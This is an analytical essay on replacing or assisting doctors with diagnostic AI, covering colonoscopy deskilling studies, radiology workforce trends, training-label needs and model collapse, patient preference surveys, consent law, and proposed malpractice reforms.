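Having several competing programs would reduce the danger, but they might share weaknesses. According to Works in Progress, training datasets usually leave out blurry images and ambiguous diagnoses. Of the radiology programs from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at a single hospital. Different companies' programs could therefore fail on the same difficult cases, and with no radiologists left to disagree, their matching diagnoses would seem correct.

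### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the program arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

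Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Their experience makes the result striking, but it also makes it unlikely that they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within a few months. Perhaps they paid less attention on days without the program's prompts, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Another reason for caution is that the study was not randomised, so seasonal variation or a change in patients could explain part of the fall, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, the doctors found just as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

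Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres wide. These are the results for unassisted colonoscopies in both countries:

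| | Before AI | After exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 36.3% |

After statistical adjustment, neither Norwegian group had changed significantly. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise and compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. These doctors had also found no more polyps with the program than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

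Two other studies are more reassuring. A Japanese team led by Okumura followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unassisted work, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the team included developers of the program, and none of the doctors were beginners. In Poland, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues studied six doctors and concluded that learning with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025).

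On this evidence, working alongside AI does not reliably make doctors worse. But the doctors in all these studies kept doing colonoscopies themselves, whereas the second premise is about doctors who stop diagnosing or never start. Someone who has never read scans without help is probably worse at judging a machine than someone who has read thousands, although these studies do not test that.

Some skills can disappear harmlessly. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) notes that CT and MRI made some of the skills needed for conventional x-rays less important. Wu also argues that doctors cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. By that test, a skill is still needed as long as someone has to check the machine that replaced it.

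### Are radiologists disappearing?

In 2016, Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists, predicting that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10 per cent. Their average pay rose 9 per cent in a year to reach 571,000 dollars in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said that his forecast was only about analysing images.

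Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage of radiologists much worse. Figures from the association of American radiology programme directors, APDR, imply that about 4,400 people took up training places from 2018 to 2021, and most of them should have qualified by now.

The number of training places is still rising. These totals combine the two entry routes into diagnostic radiology that AuntMinnie (2026) lists:

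| | Places | Filled | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 19 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 25 |

There are some signs of weaker interest in radiology. APDR reports that 15.5 per cent fewer people applied for 2026 places than for 2023 places, when applications peaked, while applicants across all specialties fell by about 2 per cent. Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted such a decline, cited a survey in which fear of AI discouraged many Canadian medical students from choosing radiology. But APDR does not say that AI caused the recent fall, and over the past year radiology lost a smaller share of its applicants than medicine as a whole. It still has about five applicants for every three places.

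The gap is larger in subspecialty training, which produces the radiologists best able to label unusual scans. The *2026 Radiology MRS Report* (2026) from NRMP, which matches American doctors to training posts, shows that 208 of 912 subspecialty places went unfilled. Only 727 people applied, and nearly all of them got a place. A likely reason is that newly qualified radiologists can already find well-paid jobs. If so, the shortage of radiologists is reducing the supply of the most specialised ones.

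Works in Progress offers several explanations for why AI has not reduced demand for radiologists. Most programs answer one narrow question about one type of scan. In a 2012 study at three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General became almost twice as productive at reading CT scans, and none lost their jobs. In the US, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

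Another explanation is that the rules protect radiologists' jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The employment figures therefore reflect AI assisting radiologists whom hospitals must keep, and are weak evidence about what would happen if the law let machines report scans alone. If machines read 70 per cent of scans with no radiologist, the number of scans would have to more than triple to leave radiologists with as much reading as before.

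### How many expert labels do machines still need?

Developers now have several ways to avoid most of the labelling by panels of doctors that was usual in 2019.

In self-supervised learning, a program learns from unlabelled images. In *RadJEPA*, Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026) trained a program on about 840,000 unlabelled chest x-rays by having it predict features of one part of an image from another part. This teaches a program what chest x-rays look like, but not which patterns are called pneumonia. To make their program write reports, the researchers still had to connect it to a language model and train the combination on existing reports. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to CT scans, aiming to learn each new task from a few labelled scans. Froomkin and colleagues had expected learning from unlabelled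 data to help, but thought that some labels would always be needed to tell the machine what to look for.

Developers can also extract labels from the reports that radiologists write every day. *More performant and scalable* (2025) did this with a large language model. An image program trained on those labels performed as well as one trained on labels from an older tool, which had required people to annotate thousands of reports by hand. *GreenRFM* (2026) also turns routine reports into training labels. In *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision–Language Models for Radiology*, Salcan, Ging and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.2 million image-text pairs from clinical practice and used software to mark the locations of findings that people would once have outlined by hand.

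These methods need fewer labelling sessions but depend more on practising radiologists. A hospital could keep a small panel of experts after machines had taken over routine work, but it would lose its supply of millions of ordinary reports because radiologists would no longer be writing them.

Biopsies and later outcomes often provide better training labels than a radiologist's opinion. Works in Progress says that the diagnoses in training collections usually come from either a laboratory test such as a biopsy or the agreement of two or three experts. For many cancers, then, a developer can get the diagnosis without a radiologist. But a pathologist has to examine the tissue, and pathology is one of the specialties that Froomkin and colleagues expect machines to take over.

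General language models depend on doctors and medical researchers, who wrote much of the text that lets these models already outperform doctors on difficult written cases. The models seem to need expert labels least, since they learn from ordinary text, but they can't learn from text about a new disease or a new type of scan until someone has studied and described it.

By a rough calculation, labelling scans may take little specialist time. If three experts each spend two minutes on every one of 100,000 scans, the work takes 10,000 hours, or about a year for six people working full-time. If a self-supervised program needs only 2,000 labelled scans, it takes 200 hours. A specialty could therefore shrink a great deal and still have enough people to label scans. It would be harder to keep those few people skilled and to have someone who knows each rare disease. One possible solution is a permanently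 funded group of experts.

Testing the machines also requires experts. No matter how a program learned, a hospital can measure its accuracy only on cases whose correct answers are known, and Froomkin and colleagues point out that these answers also came from people.

### When machines write the records

If developers take their labels from routine reports, it matters who writes those reports. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that almost a third of American hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use by 2024. The text it writes stays in patients' records, and developers may later use it as training data.

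The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, on 216,307 radiology reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy on those reports alone and repeated the process. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and the sampled reports no longer mentioned any masses, nodules or fractures. A model tends to reproduce common findings more faithfully than rare ones, and once a finding has vanished from the reports, the next model cannot learn it.

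Across the study, the rate at which models issued reassuring reports despite a life-threatening condition tripled to 40 per cent. Doctors who did not know the documents' source judged them clinically useless after two generations. A newer and much larger model, Qwen3-8B, also deteriorated when the researchers trained it in the same way on notes about glaucoma, an eye disease. The terms that distinguish the disease's subtypes became 78.5 per cent less common.

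This was a worst case because, after the first round, the models were trained without human writing and nobody corrected their reports. Real records will contain a mixture of human and machine text for many years. He and colleagues found that mixing in real data and filtering out poor text preserved much of the variety, whereas producing more synthetic text did not. A health system could therefore prevent most of the damage by recording which reports a person had written or properly checked. If doctors signed the machine's reports without reading them, the record would be misleading, and developers would mistake machine text for expert opinion.

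### DeLong's objection

The economist Brad DeLong objected in his commentary at Equitable Growth (2018) that doctors will still judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. For many cancers this is a good objection. If a machine reports a tumour, a surgeon or radiologist takes a sample and a pathologist examines it. The machine's developers then learn whether the diagnosis was right, even if no human read the scan.

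When a machine reads the scans, doctors investigate only the patients it selects. Suppose it reads scans from 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. It recalls 500 women, including 80 of those with cancer, and biopsies or further scans give the right answer for all 500. The other 20 women with cancer go home, and their records describe their scans as normal. If developers retrain the machine on these records, they teach it to repeat those 20 mistakes.

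A screening service can correct some mislabelled scans years later by linking them to a cancer registry. Other errors may never be found. A paper by He and colleagues describes a patient with a slightly collapsed lung whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly list no acute findings. Later systems trained on those reports would learn to classify such an image as normal.

DeLong's objection also depends on the later doctor forming an independent opinion. For more than half the patients in Google's study at a Boston clinic, the reference answer was based on the clinicians' opinion in the chart. If a machine had diagnosed those patients alone, the chart would have contained the machine's diagnosis instead, and a doctor reviewing it later could have done little more than compare that diagnosis with itself.

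### Which specialties are most at risk?

The argument is strongest where the right answer depends on expert judgment and machines could take away most of the experts' practice:

| | Where the right answer comes from | Would doctors still get practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening scans | Biopsies and cancers that appear later | Little, if machines clear most scans alone |
| Scans for conditions that are rarely biopsied | Mostly the agreement of radiologists | Little, if machines report alone |
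| Pathology | Mostly the judgment of pathologists | Little, if machines read the slides |
| Colonoscopy | Laboratory examination of the tissue | Yes, while doctors perform the procedure |
| General medicine | Tests for some patients, clinicians' opinions for others | Yes, while doctors examine and treat patients |

Pathology may therefore deserve more protection than radiology, although radiology gets most of the attention. Developers of programs for mammography and colonoscopy rely on pathologists to tell them which growths were cancerous or likely to become so. If pathologists lost their skill, the labels in those fields would get worse too.

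In cancer screening, there is fairly little need for radiologists' labels, but radiologists are still useful for noticing a sudden fall in accuracy. General medicine will probably have plenty of doctors, but many of its diagnoses have no independent check, so a machine's errors could enter the records and stay there.

The danger to American radiology depends on a rule change that has not happened yet. After such a change, mistakes would be slow to correct. A breast screening service that relied on outcomes to monitor its machine might take more than three years to discover that the machine had got worse, and a new radiologist needs at least five years of training after medical school. A country that had closed its training programmes could therefore be short of radiologists for at least eight years after the machine began to fail.

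## Can the choice be left to patients?

Patient choice can settle part of the question. People differ widely in what they want, so it makes sense to let them ask for a doctor. But some patients are unable to choose, others can afford only one option, and people who choose for themselves have little reason to pay for the expert labels that future patients will need.

### What a patient would choose between

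A breast screening service could tell each woman that, on the British figures, Google's program finds more cancers than a single radiologist but also raises more false alarms. It would also tell her the price and the waiting time, and she would choose the program, the radiologist or both.

Many women would probably choose to have both a radiologist and the program read their scans, since that sounds safest. Their choice is incomplete until the service explains what happens when the two disagree. If the radiologist makes the final decision, the woman may get a less accurate reading than the program alone would have given her. If either can recall her, a cancer is less likely to be missed, but a false alarm is more likely.

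### What people say they want

Americans' stated comfort with medical AI seems to depend on whether the survey question mentions a clinician's oversight. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable. Gallup asked about AI decisions that a clinician could review and override, and *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of Americans were comfortable with them. The two polls may differ in other ways, but the clinician's ability to override the AI is the most likely reason for the gap.

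Questions about comfort also leave people to guess how good the machine is. In choice experiments, researchers tell respondents how good it is and have them choose between imaginary services that differ in several features. The researchers then work out how much each feature affects the choice. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine a rash that a booth photographs and an AI model diagnoses. Each person made six choices between two visits, all at the same price.

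| Feature of the visit | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A clinician is present | 18.4 |
| AI matches a general practitioner* | 19.1 |
| AI matches a specialist* | 24.8 |
| AI beats a specialist* | 32.5 |
| AI learned from representative data, compared with no information | 11.9 |
| The Food and Drug Administration has approved the AI | 11.1 |

*Compared with an AI that is worse than a general practitioner.

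A clinician's presence had an effect of 18 points, which was smaller than the difference between a poor AI and an excellent one but larger than the 13 points between an AI that matches a general practitioner and one that beats a specialist. If the effects simply add up, the average respondent would slightly prefer a clinician with the weaker of those last two AIs to the stronger one alone. Some respondents may have wanted the clinician there to catch errors, so the 18 points do not measure a pure preference for human company.

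Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies of this type, covering patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI studied.

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, offered 802 Australians of screening age various imaginary programmes. Participants were deeply divided, but on average they would accept AI in place of one of the two radiologists if their results came 10 days sooner. They would accept AI alone only if results came 39 days sooner, which is impossible because the current wait is about 14 days. Greater accuracy would not be enough either. By the study's estimates, improving the AI from one that beats 75 per cent of radiologists to one that beats them all would offset only about half of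 the dislike of AI alone.

Yet 40 per cent of the participants cared most about accuracy and had no significant objection to AI alone. Another 42 per cent were strongly against it. The remaining 18 per cent also disliked it, and worried about who owned the program and whether its training data represented all women. Any single rule for everyone would override the wishes of a large group.

Some of this aversion may be a wish for a second opinion. The Australian study compared AI alone with two specialists who could also see the AI's results, so choosing AI alone meant giving up two further opinions. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, separated the wish for a second opinion from the preference for a human. They asked readers of a British eye charity's newsletter to rank ways of assessing images of the retina.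 The 181 people who finished the survey cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked at all. They had no significant preference between a human and an AI, either as first reader or as checker. The respondents were self-selected, and more than half of those who began the survey did not finish it.

Patients may want a person more when they need a conversation. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consultations before surgery, reports that patients preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI with more accurate information. However, the study's text and its printed question give the two options opposite labels, so it is unclear which one patients preferred.

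### What people do

Many Americans say they distrust medical AI, but a growing number use it. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32 per cent had sought health advice from AI in the past year. Of those who had used it for physical health, 69 per cent trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it. In June, another KFF poll (2026) found that 29 per cent were using AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17 per cent two years earlier.

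Over the same two years, the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52 to 42 per cent, according to Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026). Its poll also found that 51 per cent had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. This figure is hard to reconcile with KFF's 32 per cent, unless it covers a longer period or only people who use AI.

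People who ask a chatbot about their health are not necessarily giving up their doctor, and most use both. In KFF's survey, 58 per cent of those who had used AI for physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that 59 per cent of people who use AI for health information use it for research before an appointment, and that only 4 per cent strongly trust its accuracy.

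A smaller group uses AI instead of seeing a doctor. Raynes and Maese estimate that about 14 million American adults, or roughly one in twenty, have skipped a visit after using AI. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the survey wording, which covers visits that people would otherwise have made. Some of those visits would have been unnecessary, and the figure does not measure how many people were harmed.

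Cost affects these decisions. A fifth of the AI users in KFF's survey said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they turned to AI, as did a third of those with household incomes below $40,000. Without AI, people who cited cost may have had no advice at all.

There is less evidence about services that diagnose with AI. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of screening for diabetic eye disease, includes a study in which 12 of 55 patients preferred manual screening, half of them because of trust. In another study, two thirds of 75 patients were very satisfied with screening by AI. Patients liked getting the result immediately, a benefit that people answering a survey about AI in general would not think of.

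### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A patient could accept that the machine is more accurate and still want a doctor. It helps to consider four reasons separately, because a reason may justify letting patients ask for a doctor but not giving one to everyone.

One is that somebody should be answerable. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug et al., 2021) reports a choice experiment in Denmark in which people cared most that a physician kept final responsibility for treatment. A doctor can apologise, justify the decision and lose a licence. But a doctor can answer for a system without reading every scan, as the head of a radiology department already answers for colleagues' work. Patients cannot arrange for someone to be answerable after they have been harmed, so the law has good reason to make every service name a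 responsible person in advance. That duty falls on the hospital and does not require a doctor to review each case.

Patients may also want an explanation. A radiologist can point to a shadow on the scan and describe what it usually means, but if a program made the diagnosis, the radiologist may only be able to guess why. This supports a right to ask, since only some patients want an explanation.

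The patient's values are another reason. Ploug and Holm (2020) argue in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* that doctors help patients form their preferences and act on them. Even a screening result involves a value judgment, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. A woman who dreads an unnecessary biopsy might want a different threshold from the one the service uses for everybody. A doctor could ask her, but so could a well-designed program. In Google's simulated consultations, the actors rated its program AMIE above doctors on nearly every measure. For treatment decisions, doctors should have a duty to offer everyone this conversation, and patients can decline it.

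Finally, some people feel that a machine's decision does not treat them as people. A minority of the eye patients in Clinton and colleagues' survey wrote that humans should make decisions about humans. Only this reason, of the four, could apply to patients who are happy with the machine, so it could in principle justify requiring a doctor for everyone. It is also the hardest to defend against an informed patient's wishes. If a woman understands both options and prefers the program, making her accept a radiologist's decision does not obviously show her more respect.

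Ploug and Holm defend a patient's right to withdraw from AI diagnosis, which is narrower than a ban. Their reasons include that AI can be biased and opaque, and that patients may reasonably worry about its effects on society. That worry gives a patient a reason to refuse on principle, but one refusal will not change how hospitals work.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which considers government decisions such as those on bail and welfare, the legal scholar Aziz Huq, however, doubts that any general right of this kind is justified. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. That would suit the Australians who put accuracy first, but it offers little to someone who wants to talk to the person deciding.

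### Rights to a human, to notice and to consent

European law already contains a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The exceptions include explicit consent, but people who consent can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

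The word "solely" could make this right easy to avoid, because a hospital might have a doctor sign whatever the program produces. European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement does not avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might cover a program's diagnosis that doctors nearly always accept.

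In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Glenn Cohen concluded that existing American consent law generally does not require doctors to tell patients that AI helped with a recommendation. Possible exceptions include cases where the patient asks or the AI has an unusually large role.

Patients want more than this. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of respondents in the Pew survey said a provider should tell them if AI makes a diagnosis, and 63 per cent wanted more say over its use. Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* reports that, in a November 2025 poll of 1,000 adults, 54 per cent wanted to give permission each time AI is involved in diagnosing or choosing treatments, and another 32 per cent wanted only to be notified.

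States are filling some of the gap. Horowitz (2026), in *States are writing their own playbook*, describes separate state rules on chatbot disclosure, software that takes notes during appointments, and mental health. Two laws show what disclosure can involve:

- In California, since January 2025, hospitals and clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must disclose it and explain how to reach a human. They need not do so if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.
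- In Texas, since January 2026, providers must tell patients about AI used in their care by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

Neither law gives the patient a right to have a doctor make the diagnosis instead. Disclosure helps a patient who can go elsewhere, but it changes little if every hospital in the area uses the same program. California's exemption may encourage hospitals to have someone review messages, but it may equally encourage cursory reviews. The notice is useful to patients only if it says who makes the decision and what they can do about it.

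### Who is able to choose?

Choice requires information that most patients lack. In the Pew survey, 46 per cent did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Only 21 per cent of the Australians in Pearce and colleagues' study knew that two radiologists read each mammogram and that a third settles disagreements, so most could not have described the service that AI might replace.

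Even a clear accuracy figure can mislead patients if nobody has tested the program on their group. Patients would usually ask their doctor for advice. Bracic and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were much more likely to choose AI if they learned that it was accurate or if a primary care clinician nudged them towards it. A doctor whose job depends on the patient's choice may therefore give biased advice.

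Other patients, such as those who arrive unconscious, cannot choose at all, and a relative may not be there to help. Hospitals therefore need a default, and lawmakers or managers have to decide whether it includes a doctor. Asking permission each time would also be difficult if a hospital used a dozen programs in one admission. A single choice on arrival would be easier to manage but less informed.

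A good argument for offering choice is that it may keep people in screening. The British program finds 93 cancers for every 75 the radiologist finds, so a fall in attendance of about a fifth would cancel the gain. Pearce and colleagues predict a fall of only 5.3 per cent if AI replaces one of the two readers instead of assisting both. But 12 per cent of their participants said they would not attend under any of the AI programmes they had picked. Some of them might attend if they could choose human readers, although people do not always do what they say in surveys.

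### An economy class?

If Wachter is right that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", poorer patients will get worse care. If *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is right that such care will be better, richer patients will pay extra for a less accurate diagnosis, though they may still get more time and attention.

Prices could create these tiers even if the law gives everyone a free choice. Suppose a hospital keeps three radiologists for patients who want a human reader, and pays each the American average for radiologists of 571,000 dollars. Their pay comes to about 86 dollars per patient if 20,000 patients a year choose them, but about 857 dollars if only 2,000 do. Each patient who switches to the machine raises the price of the human option for the rest. An insurer could then refuse to cover it, leaving some patients with a legal right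 to ask for a doctor that they could not afford to use.

The people most likely to be diagnosed by AI are also those who trust it least. Yam and colleagues found that 55 per cent of upper-income Americans expect AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25 per cent of those with lower incomes. If insurers pay only for AI, many poorer patients will be diagnosed by it without having chosen it.

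Banning the cheaper service would not necessarily help patients who cannot get a doctor's appointment. Their alternative is to wait or go without, and even Wachter's economy class could be better than that. The danger is that a health system will use the machine as a reason to stop trying to provide doctors. A public insurer could reduce that danger by covering a doctor for anyone who asks, but taxpayers or other patients would have to pay for it.

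### Why patients would underpay for training data

Human readings give doctors practice and produce labels, which help later patients, but patients choosing for themselves have little reason to pay for them. Suppose a human reading costs 30 dollars more than the machine's and is worth 50 dollars to future patients, spread over a million people. Society gains 20 dollars from each reading, but the patient who pays the extra 30 dollars gets back a tiny fraction of a cent. A patient who cares only about the result will therefore choose the machine.

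Some patients will choose a doctor for other reasons, and their scans will incidentally provide expert labels. But the number of these patients will depend on prices and fashion, not on how many labels developers need. Their scans may also be unrepresentative. If mostly wealthy patients pay for human readers, most new expert labels will come from wealthy patients' scans. The respondents in Bracic and colleagues' experiment wanted an AI that had learned from representative data, but a market in which each of them chose separately might not produce one.

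Patients seem willing to contribute their scans. The Australians had no significant preference between a screening service keeping their data for their own care and using it, without identifying them, to improve the AI. But the expert's time is the expensive part, and a health system that wants more of it than patients buy will have to fund or require it some other way.

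## How could malpractice law be changed to keep doctors involved?

A health system that wants more human diagnosis than patients will pay for could try changing malpractice law. Froomkin and colleagues consider four changes: reviving the locality rule, exempting doctors who do not use AI, protecting doctors who override it, and requiring both a machine and a doctor. They prefer the last, which they call the "least-worst" solution. It is the best of the four, but it achieves least when machines are very accurate, which is the situation it is meant for.

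### Six tests for a solution

Froomkin and colleagues say that a good solution would:

- have no harmful side effects on other areas of law, ethics or technology
- encourage the best treatment patients can afford, and never set a legal standard below what medicine could reasonably provide
- leave medical research, and the ability to respond to new diseases and epidemics, unharmed
- resist diagnostic monoculture and over-reliance on machines
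- let the health system keep savings from new technology
- respect the view that medicine and nursing are "ineluctably human".

These aims conflict. Paying doctors to guard against monoculture, for example, uses up the savings. The last test also assumes part of what is in dispute, because a machine that diagnoses alone fails it even if patients do better. By these tests, the options compare roughly as follows:

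| | Locality rule | Broad exception | Safe harbour | Machine plus doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | Fails | Mostly passes | Mostly passes | Mostly passes |
| Best affordable care | Fails | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
| Research and emergencies | Little help | Little help | Some help | Some help |
| Resists monoculture | Little help | Little help | Some help | Some help |
| Keeps savings | Passes | Passes | Partly | Mostly fails |
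| Human medicine | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Passes if the review is real |

### The locality rule and the broad exception

If legislators revived the locality rule, a hospital that read scans without AI could defend itself by showing that similar hospitals nearby did the same. Froomkin and colleagues think this would only delay the change. Hospitals would still want accurate, cheap programs, and once enough hospitals in a district had bought them, the others would look out of date even by local standards. Unless legislators confined the rule to AI, it would also protect outdated surgery and prescribing. Froomkin and colleagues expect the lost medical progress to outweigh any temporary benefit.

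A broad exception would state that failing to use AI in diagnosis is never malpractice. It would leave the rest of malpractice law unchanged, but a patient could not sue a hospital for refusing to use a program that would clearly have found her cancer. It would also do little to keep doctors in work, because it would allow hospitals to keep them but would not stop a hospital from replacing them with a machine to save money.

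*Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion by the national bioethics councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy, distinguishes two standards of care. Under "AI Acceptance", doctors may use AI but don't have to. Under "AI Integration", proper care includes AI in some or all services, and people work alongside it. The broad exception would keep the law at AI Acceptance, no matter how good the machines became.

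### A safe harbour for overriding the machine

A narrower exception would still require doctors to consult the machine once doing so was part of the standard of care. Doctors who overrode it would be liable only for gross negligence, which here means a decision that nobody could reasonably defend. Doctors who accepted a diagnosis they should have rejected would be liable as they are now.

This would treat doctors more leniently than pilots. Froomkin and colleagues cite an article on aviation lawsuits which says that a court may infer negligence if a pilot switched off the autopilot in a crisis. They also consider keeping the machine's diagnosis out of evidence altogether, but doubt that this would work for long because jurors would come to expect to hear it.

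If a doctor overrules a machine's correct diagnosis under a safe harbour, the patient gets the wrong diagnosis and can no longer win compensation by proving ordinary negligence. A patient benefits if the doctor catches the machine's error, and is no worse off than with the machine alone if the doctor misses it. Future patients may also benefit, because the doctor's corrections give developers examples that the machine could not have produced.

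Whether today's patients gain overall depends on which overrides the rule encourages. Suppose a machine is right in 95 per cent of 100,000 cases. Under present law, cautious doctors correct 15 per cent of its errors and overturn 0.5 per cent of its correct answers. With a safe harbour they feel freer, and the rates rise to 20 per cent and 1 per cent:

| | Present law | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
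| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 750 | 1,000 |
| Correct diagnoses overturned | 475 | 950 |
| Net gain in correct diagnoses | 275 | 50 |

On these invented figures, developers get 250 more corrections to learn from, but today's patients get 225 fewer correct diagnoses. If most of the overrides doctors had been holding back were correct, today's patients would gain too. Froomkin and colleagues say nobody can predict the balance with certainty, though they expect more patients to lose a correct diagnosis than under present law.

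The experiments with mock jurors give a further reason for caution about a safe harbour. Jurors penalised doctors most heavily for dismissing an alarm that turned out to be right, so a safe harbour would mostly encourage doctors to dismiss alarms. In cancer screening, that can be more dangerous than overriding the machine when it has raised no alarm.

A legislature could reduce the danger by protecting only doctors who recorded their own opinion before seeing the machine's and then explained in writing why they rejected the machine's. Those explanations would also help developers work out what the machine had missed. Berz would similarly protect an English doctor who departed from an endorsed system's advice, provided the decision was reasonable and transparent.

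*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) suggests that hospital protocols should shield clinicians who override a *flawed* recommendation. If "flawed" means that the recommendation proves to be wrong, the shield covers the doctors who need it least, because they were right to override. A useful safe harbour also has to cover some overrides that turn out badly.

The right amount of protection may also change as machines improve. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang and Shen, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a physician chooses between a standard treatment, a personal judgment and an imperfect AI recommendation. As the AI becomes more accurate, the best level of liability for departing from standard care sometimes falls steadily and sometimes rises before it falls. The model covers treatment rather than diagnosis, but it still gives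 legislators a reason not to assume that better AI always calls for more lenient rules.

### A machine plus a doctor

Froomkin and colleagues prefer a rule that would require a hospital to use both a machine and meaningful review by a doctor to meet the standard of care. Either a legislature or the courts could adopt this rule.

One argument for requiring both a doctor and a machine, rather than creating a safe harbour, is that it takes the decision to involve a doctor away from the hospital. A safe harbour protects a doctor who is present, but it lets the hospital decide, on grounds of cost and ethics, whether to have one.

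The other reason is that the ordinary test of negligence would still apply to overrides. A patient could not win just by showing that the doctor overrode the machine, but the doctor would have to show that the override was appropriate. Froomkin and colleagues expect this to bring the number of overrides closer to what is best for patients than a rule excusing everything short of gross negligence would.

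Mostly the same groups gain and lose. Patients can still sue for ordinary negligence if the doctor carelessly overturns a correct diagnosis. Patients gain when the doctor catches a wrong diagnosis, and this may happen to more of them because every hospital must provide a reviewer. Future patients gain from the corrections and from the reviewers' continued practice. The new losers are patients who could afford a diagnosis by machine alone but not one that includes a doctor.

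Froomkin and colleagues hope that doctors will override the machine at about the right rate, but this depends on courts judging overrides fairly after a patient is harmed. Mock jurors found this difficult unless they also learned how often the AI was wrong. Froomkin and colleagues accept that legislators might have to adjust the rules further so that doctors are not too afraid to disagree with the machine. A limited safe harbour could reduce that fear, but a generous one would bring back the excessive overrides that their rule is meant to prevent.

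Froomkin and colleagues compare the reviewing doctor to an airline pilot, who must stay in the cockpit although the autopilot does much of the flying. The comparison is of limited help because an American aviation regulation makes the pilot responsible for every flight, whereas a malpractice rule takes effect only when an injured patient sues. Keeping pilots in the cockpit also doesn't guarantee that they stay skilled. Froomkin and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's concern that pilots have become worse at flying manually in emergencies.

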